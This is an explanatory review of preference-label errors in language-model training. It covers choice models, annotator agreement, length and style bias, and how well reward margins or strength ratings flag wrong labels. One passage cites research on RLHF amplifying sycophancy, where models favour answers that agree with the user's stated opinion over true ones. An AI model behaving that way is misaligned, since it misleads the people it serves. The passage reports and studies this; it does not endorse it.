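# Can features of two responses predict when a human preference label is wrong?

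## What does it mean for a preference label to be wrong?

A preference label records one person's choice between two responses to the same prompt. To collect one, the developer of a language model shows an annotator the prompt and both responses, together called a preference pair, and asks which response is better. Developers train chat assistants on many thousands of these labels to teach them which answers people consider good or bad.

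Some preference labels are wrong, and a model trained on them learns the errors too. If wrong labels tended to occur in recognizable kinds of pairs, such as those where one response is much longer or carries impressive citations, developers could check those pairs instead of paying someone to judge every pair again. Whether they do is an empirical question, but answering it requires a definition of "wrong", and researchers have used the word to mean several quite different things.

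### How a choice becomes training

To build InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one badly misplaced response can make as many as eight labels wrong. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) had crowdworkers chat with a model, pick which of two replies to continue with at each turn, and mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong they were.

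The labels then usually train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The chance that the annotator picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

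Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces each response's score in the formula with the logarithm of a ratio, multiplied by a constant. The ratio is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy. Training on a label therefore directly raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

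Suppose the reward model already gives the better response a lead of 2. The training penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice) is 0.13 if the label agrees and 2.13 if it doesn't, so a wrong label changes the model much more than a right one. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism, that a misclick gets the same weight as a careful judgment. The formula does allow for some contrary choices. With a lead of 1, it predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favor the lower-scoring response. But it doesn't correct for consistent bias, so if annotators regularly choose responses for some irrelevant property, the reward model learns to give that property a higher score.

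### Slips, systematic mistakes and differences in taste

A slip is a choice the annotator would take back on a second, careful look. Inattention, misreading and bad instructions all cause slips. In early versions of their work on harmful responses, Bai and colleagues asked people to provoke the model into bad behavior while also picking its least harmful reply, which confused some workers and led to errors in the data. Asking the same person twice can reveal slips. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, though some of that is probably wavering over close calls.

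Annotators tend to repeat systematic mistakes on a second look, because something irrelevant misleads them even when they are paying attention. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues call one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response sounded assertive. Carelessness is a poor explanation for this, because when the researchers included responses to a different prompt as an attention check, annotators rated them below the proper response over 97% of the time.

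Then there are people who simply want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively, even after the researchers had set aside pairs with nothing but ties and slight preferences. Reading through samples of these disagreements, the researchers put most of them down to taste or to prompts with more than one sensible reading. Differences over the right amount of detail figured in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which one annotator may have noticed and another not, figured in 14% and 24%. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

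That finding is important, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, and the three who coded the same examples agreed only moderately with one another. Someone who picks the longer answer may enjoy detail, or may assume without checking that a longer answer is more thorough. The label is the same in both cases, so a disagreement classified as "verbosity" could contain a systematic mistake, and the label alone can't show whether it does.

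The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Slips vary from one annotator to another, so adding annotators dilutes them, but it won't correct a mistake that most people make. When people want different things, there is no correct label until someone decides whose preference should count. Cao and colleagues accept this and treat legitimate disagreement as equivalent to noise, since their algorithm is designed to find a single collective preference. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) prefer to sort tasks by how subjective they are. If two people count the name "Susan" in a document and get different totals, one of them has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, researchers should keep the disagreement because it is informative.

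### Wrong by which standard?

Whether a preference label is wrong depends on the standard it is compared with. In an invented example, a hiker asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 meters. Response A says in one line that it boils at about 90 °C. Response B gives three friendly, well-organized paragraphs on cooking at altitude, but states that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. The annotator picks B. The label is wrong if the standard is factual accuracy. But if four out of five other annotators also pick B, it is right by majority vote.

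Studies of preference labels use four such reference standards, and each has its own blind spot.

A **verified answer** is a looked-up fact, a known solution to a math problem, or a program that passes its tests. It is the firmest of the four standards where it exists, but much of what people ask a chat assistant has no verified answer. It also can't distinguish between two responses that are both correct or both incorrect, or show that an annotator overlooked padding, rudeness or a missing explanation. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two texts were similar.

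With a **constructed quality order**, researchers produce the responses so that one should be better, for instance by deliberately damaging a good answer. JudgmentBench uses constructed quality levels. The order can be wrong if the supposedly worse response turns out better in a way nobody intended, and researchers can't detect this from the order alone. Something similar happened when Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious and unsure. They checked the results themselves and found fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in the ordinary ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be false.

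In a **separate expert or rubric rating**, someone with more knowledge or time judges the responses again, as in the clinicians' safety ratings discussed later under tone and citations. Hosking and colleagues did this for 300 examples of each type of error, and conceded that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. This standard misses whatever the experts get wrong and anything users care about that the rubric leaves out. Experts also disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion presumably corrected many mistakes, although some researchers may also have given up a reasonable minority view.

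A **majority vote** is cheap and needs no expert. It helps against slips. In the same summarization project, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But it cannot reveal an error that most annotators share, as in the boiling water example. Xu and Jurgens add that experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks, in which case the vote marks them as mistaken. The vote also marks people with sincere but unusual tastes as mistaken.

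An annotator error is always an error relative to a stated reference standard, so two studies that use different standards can report different error rates for the same labels even if both count correctly.

### How often annotators agree

Most published figures on label quality measure how often people agree with each other, not how often they match an outside standard. The early figures fall mostly between 60% and 80%, but comparing them directly is risky because the conditions vary so much. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, and reported agreement both with and without tied votes. Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed more often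 when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they had to combine both into one choice.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of about 40,000 human-labeled comparisons, reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa. This measure is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
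|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers with each other, best of four texts | about 60% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Labelers with each other, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Training labelers with each other; a separate group of labelers with each other | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | Labelers with each other, first turn of the conversation | 81% without ties; 63% with ties |
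| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Crowdworkers: one combined question; helpfulness alone; safety alone | 61.65%; 69.00%; 66.53% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Annotators, unfiltered: MultiPref; HelpSteer2 | kappa 0.268; 0.389 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | Annotators, after filtering | kappa above 0.8 in every subset |

The large jump in agreement in the last row may partly reflect better annotation, since the dataset's creators credit strict recruitment and the removal of under-performing annotators. But they also removed outlier annotations and samples with high disagreement before they calculated the figure. Removing the most contested pairs raises agreement whatever the annotators are like, so the 0.8 describes the finished dataset much better than it describes how people judge two responses when they first see them.

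The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the share of labels that are wrong, even in the simplest case. Suppose every pair has a right answer and two annotators each err on a fraction *e* of pairs, independently of one another. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs. If they agree on 73% of pairs and disagree on 27%, then about 16% of each annotator's labels are wrong.

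Without those favorable assumptions, agreement between annotators may not indicate how many labels are wrong. If a confident tone fools both annotators on the same 30% of pairs and they get all the others right, they always agree, yet 30% of the labels are wrong. If they disagree only because they like different amounts of detail, there may be no errors at all. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who worked hard to achieve high agreement in classifying violence on television. The labelers did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

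### Where "20 to 40 percent" comes from

Papers on training with unreliable labels often open with the claim that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. This claim goes back to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The paper defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as the judgment of domain experts, and supports the range with a table of noise rates from earlier work.

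Only one of the ten entries in that table concerns human annotators. The other nine measure how often AI judges and reward models fail to reproduce human labels. These rates are calculated by assuming the human label is correct, so they can hardly be evidence that human labels are wrong.

The human entry is 19 to 37%, which Gao and colleagues, citing Zheng and colleagues, describe as the share of noisy preferences from crowd workers. Subtracting the 81% and 63% agreement rates in the table above from 100% gives exactly these numbers, so they appear to be rates of disagreement between people, with no ground truth involved. Zheng and colleagues considered these labelers more skilled than average crowd workers. The 37% figure also includes cases where one person called a tie and the other picked a winner.

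Later papers state the claim more strongly. Cao and colleagues write that 20 to 40% of pairs "can be noisy", citing Gao and colleagues and a 2013 paper on noisy labels that is older than any of these datasets. *PORT* (2026), a paper on another training method, states that 20 to 40% of annotations in commonly used datasets "contain labeling errors", and instead cites the paper that introduced the ROPO method. The true error rate in some dataset may well lie in that range, by some standard, but the table behind the claim does not establish this.

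## How could features of a pair carry information about error?

Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model is enough to show when a feature of a pair can help find wrong labels.

### A choice model with quality and style

Let A be the better response by whatever reference standard applies. The chance that the annotator picks it is

P(A chosen) = σ(βΔq + γΔs)

- σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).
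- Δq is the quality gap. It is positive because A is better.
- Δs is the style difference, for instance how much longer A is than B. If B is longer, it is negative.
- β is how strongly the annotator responds to quality.
- γ is how strongly the annotator responds to style when quality is equal. At γ = 0, style makes no difference.

The annotator errs by picking B, so the chance of an error is σ(−βΔq − γΔs). With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and a quality gap of 1, it comes out as follows:

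| Style difference | βΔq + γΔs | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Favors A by 2 | 2 | 12% |
| None | 1 | 27% |
| Favors B by 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Favors B by 4 | −1 | 73% |

The quality gap is the same in every row, and only the style changes. The boiling water example could belong in the last row.

In the third row, B's advantage in style exactly cancels A's advantage in quality. Beyond that point, most annotators get the pair wrong, and adding annotators makes their majority vote more likely to be wrong. If three independent annotators each have a 73% chance of error, their majority vote is wrong 82% of the time, compared with 18% if each has a 27% chance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models used as judges. When the gap in style outweighs the gap in quality, counting wins ranks the worse response higher, however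 many comparisons are added.

Extra terms were in use long before chatbots. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics, mentions a Bradley-Terry model of baseball with an extra term for home advantage. Such terms are now common in the rankings that "arena" websites compute from visitors' votes between answers from two anonymous language models.

Those votes give some idea of how large γ is. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a model of this kind to about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even choice into roughly 52 to 48. The figure was 11% for bold text and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had far fewer votes, with 795 in the first round and 1,096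 in the second. Their γ for length was 0.17 in the first round, with an interval that included zero. It was 0.39 in the second, which would turn an even choice into about 60 to 40. If one unit of style means one standard deviation, the 0.5 in the worked example is on the high side and a style advantage of 4 would be rare.

These estimates can reflect answer quality as well as bias, because both studies give each language model a single quality score, which doesn't capture differences in quality between that model's answers. If a model's longer answers also tend to be more complete, the style coefficient absorbs the difference. Zilinskas and colleagues warn about this and say that controlling for length can remove useful information about quality.

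### Difficulty and bias

A feature can predict label errors by marking pairs that are hard to judge, or pairs where something biases the annotator toward the worse response.

Difficulty affects the chance of error through the quality term. If the gap in the example shrinks from 1 to 0.5, with no difference in style, the chance of error rises from 27% to 38%. At a gap of 0.1 it is 48%. A long or technical text can also increase error by lowering β, because an annotator who skims responds less to quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses β to represent annotation quality and varies it from 0.5 to 10 in its experiments. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) instead describes an annotator who sometimes labels properly and sometimes picks at random. In both cases the error rate can approach 50% but never exceed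 it, since an annotator who can't tell the responses apart is guessing.

Asking people the same question again gives some evidence of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same response 68% of the time. They were inconsistent enough on the pairs they had first called "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, and repetition is a poor test for bias. If the two judgments are independent, an annotator with a 27% chance of error on a pair would make the same choice twice 61% of the time, and so would an annotator with a 73% chance of error.

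Bias acts through the style term and pushes labels in a particular direction. A preference for long answers prevents errors when the better response is longer and causes them when it is shorter. Bias can also push the error rate well past 50%, which difficulty can't do. Psychologists make a similar distinction in signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies to language models. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and bias is how far the observer leans toward one kind of response regardless of which is correct.

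Features other than length could also bias labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a preference for answers that agree with the opinion in the user's prompt, even when another answer is true. Annotators with this bias would favor opposite sides of a debate for users with opposite opinions. The responses alone wouldn't reveal this bias, so the feature has to record which response agrees with the prompt. γ can also be negative. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that automatic measures of translation quality mostly underrate longer translations of equal true quality.

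The reference standard determines whether a preference for length belongs in Δq or Δs. If detail counts towards quality under the standard, some of the difference in length belongs in Δq, but if only factual accuracy counts, all of it belongs in Δs. *compar:IA* (2026), an earlier paper on the French arena, notes that style is hard to separate from genuine preference in users' votes.

### Signed and unsigned features

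Length could lead to label errors in two ways. Two long responses may tire the annotator, while one response that is much longer than the other may simply look more thorough. Capturing both effects requires measuring the pair's total length as well as the difference in length.

A signed feature records which response has more of something. Chatbot Arena, a large English-language arena, uses one that *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives as

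(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length divided by the total length is 0.5 for responses of 300 and 100 words, and −0.5 if the responses trade places. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* why a model of choices needs terms that change sign like this. If A has a 70% chance of beating B, then B must have a 30% chance of beating A when the order is reversed, and two identical responses must each have a 50% chance. Adding a term that stays the same when the order is reversed, such as the average length, breaks both rules.

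Unsigned features stay the same after the swap. The average length of the two responses is 200 words in either order, and so is the absolute difference in length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses both features in an error model for DPO, partly on the grounds that long responses are harder work for annotators. Both are sensible measures of difficulty, but they have the same value whether the label favors the longer response or the shorter one, so no weight on them can represent a preference for length.

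An example with 1,000 invented pairs shows what gets lost. The β, γ and quality gap are the same as before. One response in each pair has a length advantage of 2, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs.

- In the 500 pairs where the longer response is better, annotators choose it 440 times and wrongly choose the shorter one 60 times.
- In the 500 pairs where the shorter response is better, they choose it 250 times and wrongly choose the longer one 250 times.

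Annotators therefore choose the longer response 690 times, and 36% of those labels are wrong. They choose the shorter one 310 times, and 19% of those are wrong. A developer who uses only the absolute difference in length sees a 31% error rate across these pairs, compared with 27% for pairs of equal length, and might conclude that uneven pairs are slightly harder to judge. The developer would miss that labels for the longer response are almost twice as likely to be wrong as labels for the shorter one.

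The useful signed feature for finding errors is therefore the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. A developer can compute it from the two lengths and the recorded label.

### Predicting choices and predicting errors

In the study by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Careful voters could produce the same figure if the longer answer really was better in most pairs, so the figure does not show that length misled them. Choices depend on the sum of the quality term and the style term, so any feature that correlates with quality will predict choices even when γ is zero. The fact that a feature predicts choices is therefore not evidence that voters made mistakes.

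Here are invented counts for another 1,000 labels:

| | Label right | Label wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator chose the longer response | 640 | 160 | 20% |
| Annotator chose the shorter response | 160 | 40 | 20% |

Someone who always guesses that the annotator chose the longer response will be right 800 times out of 1,000. But that person can't use length to find the wrong labels, because the error rate is 20% in both rows.

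The annotators in this table are still heavily biased toward longer responses. They mislabeled only 6% of the 680 pairs in which the longer response was better (the 640 in the top left and the 40 in the bottom right), but half of the 320 in which the shorter response was better. Longer responses are better often enough to offset this bias, so a label favoring the longer response is no more likely to be wrong than one favoring the shorter response.

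So the same bias can make labels for longer responses more suspect in one dataset and not in another, depending on how often the longer response is better. In an extreme case, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The longer document was better in 99.3% of the comparisons, but the lawyers picked the better one in only 66.9%, so nearly all of the wrong labels must have gone to the shorter document. A detector that flagged every label for a shorter text would work very well on this dataset, but only because of how the researchers produced the documents.

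Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between answers to medical questions and to rate each answer. The researchers then predicted the choices from differences between the two answers, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. All the features combined, including refusals and referrals, which were nearly useless as predictors, scored 0.731. This is far less than the sum of the separate scores, so the groups largely overlap in what they predict.

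Yet the chosen answer had a lower accuracy rating than the rejected one in only 2.1% of pairs. The two answers tied on accuracy in about 37%, and a tie can't show that the choice was wrong, but leaving the ties out only raises the figure to about 3.3%. Features that predicted choices well were, by this standard, predicting choices that were mostly right. The true figure could be higher, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it generously. (Clarity and completeness were also clinicians' ratings, so a program couldn't simply read them off the text as it could with length.)

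### Two explanations for the same votes

Collecting more votes won't show which part of a preference is bias. In the last row of the first table, A is better by 1, B has a style advantage of 4, and 73% of annotators choose B, so 73% of the labels are wrong. If style instead had no effect on annotators and B were better by 1, 73% would still choose B, but only 27% of the labels would be wrong.

This works for a whole dataset. Setting γ to zero and adding half of each response's style score to its quality leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that such an adjustment is always possible when each response has its own unknown quality. They also checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts from AI judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons supplied no information about γ. Statistical software will still report a value for γ, but that value comes from a built-in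 assumption, in their case that quality and length are unrelated. Arenas get a value by assuming that each language model has a single level of quality.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that human labels have the same limitation, even when the dataset records who made each one. If annotators judge enough of the same pairs, their votes show how much more one of them favors long answers than another does, but not how much of their shared preference for long answers is bias. The votes would be the same if long answers really were better.

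Settling the matter requires information beyond the votes. Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels to check whether a correction for style brings the results closer to the truth. They also suggest presenting the same content at two lengths, so that style changes while quality stays fixed. This second method made γ measurable with AI judges, but it depends on the longer version adding nothing of value. That is easier to ensure when the added text is a stock phrase than when it is a real explanation.

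## Are labels more often wrong when the two responses are close in quality?

Under the choice model, a label is more likely to be wrong when the two responses are closer in quality. A small quality gap therefore seems like the most natural warning sign, but a developer who could measure the gap against a reference standard would already know which response was better and wouldn't need to guess which labels were wrong.

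In practice, developers can estimate how close two responses are in quality by asking annotators how strong their preference is, taking the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses (the reward margin), having another language model score both, or measuring how much the two texts differ. Each of these estimates is also affected by something other than quality.

### How much better did the annotator say it was?

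Collecting a strength rating takes almost no extra work, because the annotator gives it along with the choice. But the rating records how large the gap in quality seemed, and style affects that impression as much as it affects the choice. For example, an annotator who chooses a friendly, three-paragraph answer that gives the wrong boiling point may well rate it "much better".

Annotators' written reasons don't rule this out. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, includes such reasons, which a language model sorted by topic. Only 5.9% mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned something close to helpfulness or correctness. The paper attributes this to its instruction to focus on substance. That may be right, but an annotator who mistakes length for thoroughness would write "more complete", which counts as substance.

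People also use the scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company rated responses to general, science and coding prompts, and their ratings cluster around "better". Annotators from another company rated responses to multilingual prompts, and their ratings cluster near a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer. A "slightly better" from one group may describe the same gap as a "better" from the other.

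*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, has the best-known figures on strength of preference. Annotators chose between two responses and rated how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-level scale. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used labels held out from training to count how often each model scored the chosen response higher.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness labels | Safety model on safety labels | Safety model on helpfulness labels |
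|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% | 52.2% |

The decline is steep, but these figures measure how often the model agrees with the label. The report calls this accuracy because it treats the label as correct. The 54.7% agreement in the bottom row doesn't show how many labels are wrong. It could occur if every label were right and the model were barely better than guessing, if the model were perfect and 45% of the labels were wrong, or if the model and annotator were each right 65% of the time and erred independently.

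Two of Meta's decisions may also have made the top of the table look better. The training formula for the reward models can include a margin that pushes scores further apart for strongly rated pairs, and Meta found that this helped most on pairs that were easy to tell apart. Meta also left out of the safety data every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, and some of those choices were presumably mistakes.

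*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compares annotators with each other. In HelpSteer3-Preference, several annotators rate each pair from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better") in either direction. The researchers hid one annotator's vote, kept the pair only if the other annotators all favored the same response, and averaged the strength of those other votes. The hidden vote favored the same response as the others 96.35% of the time when the average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher, across 3,929 hidden votes.

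The perfect agreement across thousands of human judgments follows from how the dataset's creators cleaned the data. They keep the three votes closest to one another and discard the response pair if these differ by more than 2 points. The scale has no zero, so the only opposing votes that can survive are −1 and +1. A lone dissenter must therefore have rated one response "slightly better" while the other two annotators rated the other response "slightly better", which gives those two votes an average strength of 1. If two votes had an average strength above 1.5, the third could not disagree with them about which response was better.

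That leaves 118 dissenting votes, all in the group with the weakest preferences. They are not enough to measure how quickly disagreement falls as preferences get stronger, because the cleaning removed the pairs needed to measure it. Khorasani and colleagues limit their conclusion to pairs on which the other annotators agree. They add that a strong rating could come from a large gap in quality or from an ordinary gap on a prompt that is easy to judge.

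Even without the cleaning, the test would measure whether people agree with each other, so a shared mistake would count as a success. A stronger test needs pairs that someone ranked by quality in advance, such as the legal documents in JudgmentBench. The next section examines those documents at two sizes of quality gap.

### Similar texts and similar quality

Text similarity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures how much the responses differ, not whether the difference matters. Two answers to the hiker could be identical except that one says 90 °C and the other 100 °C, which makes one of them wrong. Conversely, two equally good essays may not share a sentence.

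Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, build this distinction into a single score for a preference pair. Relevant differences are in things a model should learn, such as correctness and helpfulness. Irrelevant ones are in things like writing style or sarcasm. Their score is

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

- r is the reward margin in favor of the chosen response, which stands in for the relevant differences.
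- e is the edit distance, the number of word pieces one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.
- p is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the model awaiting training gives the two responses.

The score is high when a small change in the text brings a large change in reward. Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, it had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. When they ignored the margin and picked the most similar responses, one model's win rate was 14.8% instead of 22.4%.

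These results concern which pairs are useful for training. They can't show where human annotators make mistakes, because a reward model or a fixed rule supplied every label. Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs from each dataset. Between 56% and 66% of these differences were relevant, but only 36% to 45% were both relevant and in favor of the chosen response. So in many pairs the "gap" was made up of differences in both directions, and the rejected response was better in some way that mattered.

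Two responses can be close in quality because they are nearly interchangeable or because each has a large advantage that offsets the other's. If one is much more accurate and the other much more complete, a slight change in how the reference standard weighs those two qualities can make a right label wrong.

### Errors on pairs of equal length

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, looked at where a cheap substitute for annotators fails. They ran each response through a language model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on about 500 labeled pairs to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs.

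It matched the recorded label on roughly 58 to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Bai and colleagues collected, 60 to 63% in UltraFeedback, and 75 to 80% in Nectar. The researchers read through the misses and found that those in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs of similar length, which they describe as the most subjective cases. In Nectar, the chosen and rejected responses in the misses differed in length, which the researchers attribute to the dataset.

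The pattern in two of the three datasets is at most weak evidence that close pairs produce more label errors, because responses of equal length can still differ in quality and the researchers give no counts. The errors are also the probe's, measured against labels that may themselves be wrong. Only HH-RLHF has human labels, since GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback and Nectar.

A simpler explanation that would fit all three datasets is that the probe may have relied partly on length. It would then lose a useful clue when the lengths matched, and would go wrong on uneven pairs whenever length counted against the better response. Galatolo and Beloucif don't test this, although they suggest training the probe on length-controlled pairs to avoid a length bias. They also found that keeping only the pairs on which the probe was confident barely improved its labels, so its estimate of the gap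 predicted its errors poorly.

Bad labels alone also don't explain the low score on HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif note that human agreement on that dataset is about 63%, and suggest the probe is close to the limit. However, if errors are independent, 63% agreement means each person is right about 75% of the time, and a model that always found the better response would match about 75% of the labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report a reward model that matched 72% of HH-RLHF labels from the text alone, so the probe missed some of what could be learned from these labels.

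### When the reward model disagrees with the label

If a reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, the annotator may have made a mistake. This evidence is limited because the model was trained on thousands of preference labels, often the same labels the developer wants to check.

A model trained on a mislabeled pair may have learned the wrong label, and its margin will then favor the wrong response. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the prompts into five groups and training five models, each on four of the groups. They then score every pair with the model that never saw its prompt. They warn that the results still mix annotation noise with task difficulty, unclear instructions and the model's own errors.

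Splitting the data also doesn't remove a bias that is present throughout the data. In the earlier example, style leads 73% of annotators to choose the worse response. A reward model trained on many such labels will also score that response higher, even if it has never seen this pair. It will then accept the 73 wrong labels in every 100 and flag the 27 right ones.

The last column of the Llama 2 table shows that the rate of disagreement with labels depends heavily on the model. On the same set of helpfulness labels, the ones annotators felt surest about, the safety model disagreed with 35% and the helpfulness model with 19%. The two models therefore preferred different responses on at least 16% of these labels, and one of them must have been wrong each time. A developer who used the safety model to look for errors would have flagged about a third of the annotators' most confident judgments,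 mostly because that model was meant to judge safety. The same problem affects the detectors based on reward margins that a later section tests on real human labels.

A separate language-model judge avoids the circularity if it hasn't learned from the same labels, but its judgments then reflect its own preferences instead of the labelers'. Galatolo and Beloucif had five language models relabel pairs. The largest matched 89.9% of GPT-4's labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, which has human labels, none of the five beat chance by more than about one percentage point. Those human labels aren't random, since the probe and Oprea and Bâra's reward models could both predict them to some extent. Disagreement with one of these judges would therefore be very weak evidence that an HH-RLHF label was wrong.

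### Likely errors and costly errors

Suppose a developer had a reward model whose estimates of the gap had random error but none of these biases. With β = 1 and no difference in style, the choice model gives the following results. The third column is the chance of error times the gap, which is the average quality lost by following the label. In the last column, the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer flags every label whose chosen response scores lower than the rejected one.

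| Quality gap | Chance that the label is wrong | Average quality lost | Share of flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 | 58% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 66% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 85% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 | 97% |

Errors are most common among the closest pairs, but each does little harm because the wrongly chosen response is almost as good as the other. The average loss is greatest at a gap of about 1.3, where mistakes are still fairly common and do more harm. *Llama 2* similarly states that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

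Errors on close pairs do little harm as long as they are random. Training on a label pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen text, including its style. Random errors push in both directions and largely cancel out over many pairs. But if annotators usually choose the chattier response when two are nearly tied, the errors add up, and training makes the model chattier without improving its responses.

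Labels that all lean one way can make a model worse, as one of Huang and Goyal's comparisons shows. They paired responses from two language models, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and labeled the same pairs twice, once with a reward model and once by a rule that Gemma's response always wins. The two sets of labels differed on roughly 30% of pairs. A small Llama 3.2 model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.2% to 20.0% when trained on the reward model's labels, but fell to 10.3% when trained on the rule's labels. Models trained under the rule also picked up stylistic habits from the favored responses, such as using emojis. For a Llama 2 model, though, the two sets of labels led to win rates within a point of each other, so the size of the damage is hard to predict.

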